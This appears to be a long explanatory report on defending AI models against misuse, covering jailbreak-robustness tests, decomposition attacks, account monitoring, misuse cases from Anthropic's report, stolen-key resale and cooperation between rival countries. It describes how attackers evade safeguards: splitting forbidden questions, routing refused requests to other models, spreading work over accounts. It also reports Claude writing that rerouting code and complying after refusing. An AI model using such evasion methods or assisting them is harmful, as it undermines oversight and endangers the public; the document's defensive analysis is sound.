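In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a million requests, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would have refused about 500. Anthropic says the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

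The saving is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, which worked on some but not every one of the eight questions. At the rate in the first row, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four, so the difference could be partly luck. The guarded model, the questions and the payment rules also changed between tests.

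A bounty can also miss weaknesses. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87% from the 0.38% reported in 2025. Compared with the older type of guard in the table, they fell by about a third.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

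The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, so the useful measure was how long each one took to find.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
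| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first row, a publicly known attack worked on the older model, while the newer one required a new method. These times are for specialists, and AISI expects novices to need far longer. However, each row compares only two cases. In the first row, an attack counted as successful if the model complied, even if its answer was wrong. In the other rows, the answers had to be about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on AISI's tests, calls time "a pretty rough metric".

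AISI attributes the progress to the work companies put into their defences, including classifiers like Anthropic's. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and their scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in attack success. A company that releases a more capable model therefore can't assume it will be safer.

In mid-2026, providers still differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs for four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both vulnerable.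 A hundredth of $14,000 is $140, so almost anyone could afford to jailbreak at least one of the weaker models.

AISI's results for OpenAI's models are less reassuring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 up to its launch, some within hours.

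This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI. AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning more inside knowledge of the system than an ordinary customer has. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is a minimum cost, not proof that no jailbreak exists, and it is not much money for an organised group.

### How far "model-agnostic" holds

Anthropic has used classifiers based on its small Haiku models to protect several larger ones, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think a system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier, not on the model it protects. But the tests all used Claude models, so they don't show how well the classifiers would protect another company's model.

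The probe is much less portable, because the numbers in W fit only one model's activations. A company that uses someone else's model through an API usually can't see the activations. It could still use two text classifiers in sequence, which takes about eight times as much computation as the system with the probe.

A classifier that reads only text is also usually smaller than the model it monitors, to keep costs down, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a model might communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Models fine-tuned to answer in a private code are an extreme example. Larger classifiers were more robust in tests by Sharma and colleagues, but they cost more to run. The probe avoids part of the problem by using the stronger model's own processing, but it has to be rebuilt for each model.

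The classifiers also protect a new chatbot only against the harms listed in their constitution. Other harms may face little resistance, since AISI needed just 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against other kinds of misuse. AISI suggests that a subject is easier to guard when the forbidden content has few harmless uses. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same help, so a filter as strict as the one for chemical weapons would probably block many legitimate customers. The classifiers also judge one conversation at a time and can miss harm spread over many requests.

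The guard works only if someone chooses to run it. A developer could publish one with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable such external tools.

AISI therefore sees strong safeguards on the leading closed models mainly as an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. That buffer is short in hacking, where open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

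## Monitoring accounts: from research benchmarks to Anthropic's 2026 misuse report

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests from the same user or from linked users. In tests, it catches some misuse that classifiers miss when they judge one exchange at a time. But it works only if the provider can tell which requests belong together, which many misusers work hard to prevent.

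### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Most steps in a harmful project also occur in harmless ones. In January 2025, a man who had used ChatGPT in his preparations blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that he asked how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but never asked directly how to build a bomb.

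The researchers studied attackers who split their work up on purpose. In a "decomposition attack", a weak model that refuses nothing breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones. A stronger model with safeguards answers those, and the weak model combines the answers. The strong model supplies the knowledge without ever receiving the original question. The benefit to the attacker is

uplift = share of harmful tasks solved with the attack − share the weak model solves alone

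To measure it, the team needed questions that a weak model gets wrong and a well-guarded model refuses. The existing WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge were no use for this, because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them. The team therefore built a new collection, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
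2. The team kept the 4,042 on which three strong models that seldom refuse gave the same answer, and treated that answer as correct.
3. Of these, it kept the 1,227 that Claude refused.
4. It then kept only questions that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 on biology, and the team added some on cybersecurity.

The new test is small, with only fifty questions, and three models can give the same wrong answer. But across ten models, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with only 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions.

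The table shows how many of the 50 biology questions an attacker got right. "Best jailbreak" is the highest result from four known methods, and the last column gives the result for the team's improved decomposition attack.

| Model under attack | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
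| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition made the most difference with GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the parts. If the questions have four options, as in WMDP, guessing would score 25%, so some of the 50.6% score is probably luck. Splitting up harmless questions, which the model answers anyway, gave worse results than asking them directly, so the gain seems to come from avoiding refusals rather than from the extra queries.

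### Judging users instead of requests

Splitting a harmful task also makes it harder to detect. Brown and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

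The team then used detectors to judge users. A simple version reads only a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of that set. A better version keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and has a model read them together. On simulated users who had sent between 10 and 400 requests, this raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

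That is a useful improvement, but harmless filler still raised every detector's false positive rate considerably. Keeping the worst 30 requests could also be unfair to heavy users. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest user who has sent 100 will have about one false alarm on the list, while one who has sent 3,000 will have about 30, enough to fill it. The simulation did not include users that active.

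The test was harder because the harmless users also asked questions related to hazardous biology, but Llama Guard's training on output from the same attack program made it easier. The test also assumed that the provider can trace every request to the right person.

### How weak evidence adds up

A simple calculation shows why tracing matters so much. Suppose one user in about 100,000 is a misuser, so the odds before any monitoring are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that each request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user, and that the requests are independent. Each one then multiplies the odds by 1.5:

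odds after n requests = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5^n

probability of misuse = odds / (1 + odds)

| Requests judged together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.0034% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | about 11 million | 99% |

Three requests give the provider almost no evidence of misuse, but 30 from one account make misuse more likely than not. If the misuser spreads those 30 over ten accounts, each account has only three requests and a 0.0034% probability of misuse. The provider still has all 30 requests, but it will not notice the misuse unless it links the accounts.

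The assumption of independence makes the monitor look better than it is. Real requests are not independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask more. Suppose one honest user in 1,000 is a virologist who sends exactly the same kinds of request as a misuser. There are then about 100 such virologists for every misuser. However many requests the provider collects, it can only conclude that the user is either a misuser or one of these virologists, so the probability of misuse never gets above about 1%. To raise it further, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as who the user is.

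### Redwood Research's case for monitoring and bans

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, argued that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remained easy to jailbreak. The argument depends on how much help a misuser needs. If a small team without top experts needs hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, the provider has hundreds of chances to notice and can ban the team after catching a single request.

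For biology, the proposal is that the provider leaves dangerous biology out of its main model's training data and sells a separate model that has this knowledge. Customers of that model show a passport and pay more, perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors check every request and answer, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer for life and informs the FBI. It also bans anyone who tries to jailbreak the model, since a misuser would have to practise jailbreaking it.

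Suppose the experts can read one request in 1,000, and a skilled misuser's request has only a 5% chance of being among them. Over 100 requests, the chance of catching the misuser at least once is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

This result depends heavily on the number of requests. The chance is 79% with 30 requests and 40% with ten. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough to do serious damage, though it thinks this is unlikely.

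The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. An average detection rate of 5% could instead mean that the monitors always catch one misuser in 20 and never catch the others, because their disguises always work. Monitoring a hundred requests from each misuser would then catch no more of them than monitoring one. The essay accepts that the scheme fails if someone can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. Its authors hope that varied monitors will make this very hard, since a misuser who experiments risks a ban at each attempt. They want several red teams of biologists and AI specialists to test this by trying to get about 50 varied requests through.

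Another objection is that many people might attempt misuse. With 200 misusers and a 99.4% chance of catching each, about one would succeed. Redwood Research suggests that the provider shut down the service or tighten the checks once more than three FBI investigations are open. This only works if the provider discovers the attempts in time.

For monitoring to work, the experts must also read a flagged request before the misuser has finished, so the essay suggests pausing users with many requests awaiting review. This would also affect honest customers. If experts read one honest request in 1,000, a customer who sends 100 has about a 10% chance of having at least one read.

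Hacking is different because thousands of people already do it for a living. A model mainly makes their work cheaper, so the damage depends on the total amount of help. The essay suggests that a provider could allow up to about 100,000 hacking requests and still keep the damage below $100 million, so its monitoring could be less reliable. But the provider can't move the dangerous skill to a separate service, because the main model needs to be good at programming. Checking every customer's passport may also be impractical, and without identity checks a banned user can open another account.

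Redwood Research also warns that fine-tuning complicates the scheme, because a customer could give the model knowledge that the monitors lack. None of this monitoring helps with open-weight models.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

The fullest public description of account monitoring in practice is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which is the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

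Several cases confirm that splitting up a project can help users get past safeguards outside the laboratory. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. An Iranian who was building malware and phishing pages made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less effective when the same person asked for small pieces of ordinary-looking web development.

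Sometimes even a complete conversation looked normal. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who were told that everyone was human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-play app, and no conversation revealed what the company told its customers or how it charged them, which is where the fraud lay.

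In one of Anthropic's cases, a classifier blocked a single request, and investigators then looked at everything connected to it. Another began with a tip from a group that tracks Russian influence operations. Investigators also link accounts that share servers, payment patterns or reused instructions. They tied about 70 supposedly independent news sites, with nearly 9,000 articles in some 20 languages, to one operator, and Anthropic says it stopped the campaign before it found a real audience. An AI provider may see people planning such a campaign, whereas a social media company usually sees it only after publication.

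Once investigators have identified an operation, the company bans the linked accounts, builds detectors for similar behaviour and often informs authorities or other AI companies. Banned users can still use what they have already built with Claude's help. The Yemeni group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that run without Claude. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to develop a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering some 25 million SIM cards. That system runs on local models, so the ban had no effect on its use.

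### Science or weapons work

The five biology cases best show the limits of monitoring. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries the company does not serve access to American models.

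The platform got around the classifiers by sending refused requests to a competitor's model. Claude had written much of the code for this, because the developer described it as a way to avoid needless refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Some of the traffic ran through customers with "zero data retention" contracts. Under these contracts the provider keeps no record of the conversations, so a stateful monitor has no history to analyze.

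In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks they gave limited help. The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. The other two projects concerned toxins that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic closed the accounts in both toxin cases because the users were in unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was harmful.

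The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. One would expect roughly this mix if weapons researchers and vaccine researchers ask similar questions. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five cases meant harm. It adds that some may not know the purpose of their work, and cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

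### Illicit distillation

Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. The company says that seven Chinese AI developers have done this with Claude since February 2026. It gives the number of exchanges for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
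|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly got conversations through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and then used such exchanges for training.

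This is an extreme case of harm that can't be detected from any single request, since each one may be an ordinary programming task. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a distilled model could become more capable in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely covered those subjects. The distilled model does not have the original's safeguards.

Distillation should at least be easier to notice than 100 questions about a virus, because it involves so much traffic. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one by one. It has also trained classifiers to recognise distillation and had Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes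 the transcripts less useful for training.

Better safeguards on one model can also push the activity to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best-guarded public model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model. All these attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names.

### What a selection of cases can't show

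The report shows that Anthropic catches some serious misuse, but not how much it misses. Elsewhere, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those could be 90% of such accounts in that period, in which case it missed about 92, or 10%, in which case it missed nearly 7,500.

The selection of cases also hides patterns. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models apart from one distillation case. This may be because those models have stricter safeguards, or because other misuse went unnoticed. Many cases involve China, Russia or Iran, where Anthropic offers no service and any use of Claude is a violation. A company that watches for users from these countries will find more of their projects than similar projects elsewhere. The report also doesn't include the number of honest users Anthropic banned by mistake.

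Anthropic also had reasons to want attention. The American broadcaster WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. An anonymous X user, quoted by The National (2026), complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The post is poor evidence, but outsiders do lack the account data that would settle most of these cases.

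There are still some reasons to trust the report. Anthropic admits failures that it could have left out. For example, Claude first refused but then complied in one surveillance case, and complied over many sessions in another. Microsoft had also separately described how one of the hacking groups attacked hotel guests. Neither point helps estimate what share of misuse the monitors miss. To estimate that, a provider could have testers run disguised projects on its service and count how many the monitors catch, much as Redwood Research proposed. The estimate would hold only for attackers about as skilled as the testers.

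### Stolen keys and pooled accounts

Account monitoring assumes that each account represents a person or a company. During 2026, Google documented a growing trade that undermines this assumption. In May, it described services that give criminals anonymous access to premium models by registering accounts automatically, exploiting free trials and switching to other accounts when one stops working.

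Other sellers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer to the provider. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), investigators from Google and its security firm Mandiant reported on such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes them describing a "division of labor" in which one set of criminals breaks into companies and another runs "LLM Mixers", which pool the stolen access and resell it.

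Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one mixer charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. A supplier of that mixer made more than 500,000 calls with a victim's keys in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars, or about $2 a call. A spending limit would have stopped this early, whatever the calls contained. A thief who uses less can stay hidden for longer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners.

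Pooling undermines monitoring because it can spread one person's requests over many accounts, as in the example of 30 requests and ten accounts, and can also combine many people's requests in one account. The relay behind the poxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treats them as one user may detect a suspicious combination of requests that none of them intended, or miss a real misuser whose requests are mixed with the others' harmless ones.

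A misuser also loses less from a ban when someone else supplies the account. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that access to leading models is sold at discounts of up to 97% and that some sellers replace blocked accounts for free. But ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese article on Google's September findings, reports that the average black-market price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew sharply. Growing demand or more effective bans could explain the price increase.

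Some groups avoid API providers. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models on other organisations' hijacked cloud servers, where no API provider can see its requests.

### Access by verified identity

After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone can't handle research that has both good and bad uses, because they don't reliably identify a user's intent. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The provider would check who the users are and where they work, and keep enough data to detect misuse. Everyone else would get a model with strict filters.

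Verifying identity helps because it lowers the odds of misuse before the first request. Suppose only one misuser in ten would go through verification, while every honest user would. The starting odds then drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the 30 requests that gave a 66% probability of misuse now give 16%. A provider could let verified scientists ask much more before it became suspicious, but a misuser who passed the check could also continue for longer.

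Verification also makes it harder to return after a ban, the condition that Redwood Research found essential in biology. However, confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, some backed by credible institutions, and could probably have shown genuine documents. A verification programme would have had to reject them because of their employer or country.

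Criminals can get around identity checks too. One group in Anthropic's report got automated accounts through verification on other online services and stored them for later use. It also tricked people into completing checks, then took over their verified sessions. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. Verified accounts with fewer restrictions would be worth more to such thieves than ordinary ones.

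Monitoring considerably reduces users' privacy. Redwood Research suggests telling customers explicitly that requests to powerful models are not private. According to Anthropic's report, its investigators knew that one member of a Chinese hacking group was a student applying for a job at a named security company. They could also read confidential files from people who had never chosen to use Claude, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded those people's requests to it. Most people will not object to close monitoring of spies, but to find them a provider must also store honest users' conversations. A record of who asked what, tied to passports, would attract hackers and governments. Trusted-user programmes could limit the loss of privacy by requiring proof of identity and longer storage only for the riskiest subjects.

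Wrongful bans are hard to avoid when misuse is so rare. If a provider banned people at a 66% probability of misuse, about a third of them would be innocent. Linking accounts adds to the risk because it spreads suspicion from one person to others. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building an armed drone swarm, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary work. Redwood Research would even ban close associates of a misuser, at least temporarily. A scientist who depends on a model could lose months of work to a mistaken ban, so such a system needs human review and a way to appeal.

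Exclusion by country is the crudest of these measures and the easiest to apply. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when there are signs that they are in China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. This lets it close an account without judging the research, but it also shuts out the civilian scientists who ran most of the roughly 35 projects it found. A virologist in one of these countries can't qualify as a trusted user, however harmless her work. If she uses a reseller instead, the provider will receive her requests mixed with those of the people it most wants to identify.

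## Sharing the defences between rival countries

Misusers whose accounts are closed, or whose whole country is excluded, can still try a model made elsewhere. When Claude refused requests from one platform described in Anthropic's report, the platform sent them to a competitor's model. A safeguard's effect therefore depends partly on models its developer doesn't control, some of them in rival countries. Experts in the United States and China have proposed sharing defences, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December they had not announced any exchange of safeguards.

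### The least guarded model

Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this problem "safety arbitrage". He expects terrorists, criminals and other misusers outside government to look for whichever American or Chinese system restricts them least. For a misuser who is free to choose,

cost of misuse = lowest cost of getting past the safeguards of any model that is good enough for the task

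Suppose three developers each have a model good enough for a misuser's purpose, and getting past the safeguards costs $14,000 for the first model, $1,000 for the second and $140 for the third. The misuser will choose the third and pay $140, even if the first developer makes its model ten times harder to jailbreak. If the third developer adopts the first one's original safeguards, the misuser will have to pay $1,000 to use the second model. The cost rises to $14,000 only if the second developer adopts those safeguards too.

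These amounts are invented, but they vary no more than FAR.AI's estimates for four leading models. All four came from American companies, so a misuser could find differences this large without looking abroad.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals may cost only tens of dollars. If rival companies shared their classifiers, they would therefore delay misuse only until an open-weight model became capable enough to do the same harm, which in hacking has recently taken months.

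People who misuse AI don't always choose the model that is easiest to misuse. The group in Yemen that wrote missile software with Claude kept using it even though it blocked many of the group's requests. Misusers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or they may want the most capable one. Improving the safeguards on a single model still helps, though probably less than one would expect from testing that model alone.

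### Locks on nuclear weapons

Sharing safety technology with a rival has a precedent. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents unauthorised detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

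Many defences for AI models are just as easy to explain. A team can describe simulated fine-tuning or data filtering in a paper without sharing a model, and such papers already circulate internationally. A Chinese team developed SOPHON, and TAR's developers tested it on a Meta chatbot.

The comparison between warhead locks and model safeguards fails because the owner of a model may not want the lock. An army wants its warheads to stay locked until an order comes, and it posts guards around them, so the lock has to hold only until the guards reach an intruder. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it is both owner and attacker, and can work in private on as many copies as they like. None of the defences in TamperBench withstood this kind of attack.

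Each locked Soviet weapon was one fewer that could go off without authorisation, whatever other countries did with theirs, whereas a safeguard on one AI model achieves little against a misuser who can switch to a model without it.

Zheng Lefeng, who replied to Chan from the Chinese side, adds that AI lacks the conditions that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments controlled the critical materials, made each state responsible for the companies and people under its jurisdiction, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Advanced models, computing power and data are spread across civilian life and cost little to use, so Zheng does not expect limits on quantities or materials to work. Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, notes that computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive physical footprint for inspectors to look for.

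Protecting a closed model's weights against theft is more like the nuclear lock, because here the owner does want the lock. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work on common standards for this protection, such as standards for hardware that guards weights against unauthorised access. Each company would still keep its own security arrangements confidential.

### Four risks of working with a rival

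Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where countries pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. They then identify four ways in which either could backfire:

- It may improve AI systems everywhere, including at harmful tasks. Training on human preferences, for instance, makes a model both safer and more capable.
- It may help a rival catch up with the leading country.
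- It may expose secrets from outside AI. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know its weak points.
- It may give someone an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers applied these risks to four areas and judged the first two in the table less challenging for cooperation than the last two.

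| Area | Examples | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about the chips in a data centre or the data used to train a model | Inspectors may learn secrets, and a hidden backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | Countries may shape standards to suit their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power, software for testing models | It may serve other purposes, including harmful ones |
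| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Test methods may improve a rival's models or reveal sensitive knowledge |

Verification suits cooperation between rival countries because it can be limited to confirming or refuting a specific claim. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A check on a data centre could have similar limits. Protocols also suit cooperation because they consist mostly of what all sides already know.

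Evaluations are harder to share because a good test has to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built this instruction into some products. A weapons programme could also use a test of weapons knowledge to measure its own progress. But the difficulty varies within each area. For example, Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in testing whether a model produces false or biased content than in testing its hacking skills.

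The ranking reflects the researchers' judgement of the risks of each kind of cooperation and leaves out the benefits. All 22 researchers gave affiliations outside China, and a Chinese team might weigh the risks differently. The researchers do not advise against working together on infrastructure or evaluations.

### Applying the test to safeguards

The ratings in this table come only from reasoning about how Bucknall and colleagues' four risks apply to tamper-resistance training, tamper tests, classifiers and reports on misusers. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate these items themselves.

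| What one side shares | Better models everywhere | A stronger rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods that are already public | Low | Low | Low | Some |
| Tamper tests | Low | Low | Low, if each side tests its own models | Some |
| Classifier rules | Low | Low | Low, if they stay general | Some |
| Classifier training data | Some | Some | High | High |
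| Reports on misusers | Low | Low | High | High |

Methods such as TAR do little to make models more capable, and many lower general ability. The main danger in publishing them is that attackers can study them. SpecDef, for example, fails against attackers who understand it and have the resources to train a larger model. However, a developer who publishes weights can't count on keeping the defence secret for long, since attackers can examine the weights.

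A government could also use these methods for its own purposes. SOPHON blocks whatever task the developer chooses, which could include drawing a banned political symbol.

Sharing data filtering takes more care, because the hazardous documents used to build a filter can also be used to train the missing knowledge back into a model. A developer could safely explain how to build a filter but should keep the documents private.

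Each side can run a tamper test on its own computers, so neither has to share model weights. The test gives attackers little help, because simple fine-tuning on harmful data already works well. But neither side can easily check the other's results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on "verifiable audits", which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate.

A company gives away little by sharing a general version of a classifier's written constitution, such as Anthropic's. Sharing the classifier's training data is riskier because the data include harmful answers. If these answers are accurate, people could use them as a weapons manual or to fine-tune a model to give more of them.

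Sharing the finished classifier would also be risky, because an attacker with a copy could test millions of disguised requests on a private machine without anyone noticing or closing their account. Rival countries could more easily cooperate on testing how well such classifiers work. Bucknall and colleagues don't think that working together to evaluate monitoring systems carries the same risks as evaluating models together.

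Reports on misusers are the hardest to share. A report that names accounts and servers reveals what a provider can see, and it may identify innocent customers. A misuser who works for the government receiving the report would also learn to hide better. Anthropic traced many of its cases to users in China or to Chinese state institutions, and an American company would be very unlikely to send those reports to the Chinese government. Reports that describe only a method, such as spreading work on missile software over many sessions, are much safer to share.

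### What the Brookings-Tsinghua participants propose

Chan's essay and the replies to it come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. It is a "Track II" dialogue, in which experts meet without negotiating for their governments. Chan makes three proposals.

He would like the two countries to agree on common guidelines for releasing models, including limits on answers about hacking and chemical and biological weapons. If most developers followed them, people seeking to misuse a model would gain less by switching to another. However, a company that publishes a model's weights could ensure that the model met the guidelines only on release day, because others could then remove the limits by fine-tuning.

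Chan also wants the countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and the individuals or groups that may be involved. The arithmetic of account monitoring shows what this could add. Suppose again that one user in 100,000 is a misuser and that each request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest user. A misuser sends 15 requests to an American company and 15 to a Chinese one. Each company then calculates

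odds = (1 / 100,000) × 1.5^15 = 0.0044

which is a probability of misuse of about 0.4%, far too low to act on. Together, the 30 requests give 66%. But the companies can combine them only if they know that both accounts belong to the same person, so they would have to exchange exactly the personal details that are most sensitive.

Chan's third proposal is an emergency line between the two governments. If a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, the line would help the governments find the real source before either retaliated. Unlike the other proposals, this one doesn't require either side to reveal how its safeguards work.

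O'Hanlon finds the proposals sensible but asks whether they will be enough. He thinks such efforts will succeed only if the major powers share a purpose and don't turn advanced technologies on each other. He therefore ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence both can accept. That would be a very demanding condition for agreeing on chatbot safeguards, and the nuclear locks show that rivals can share a safety device during an arms race.

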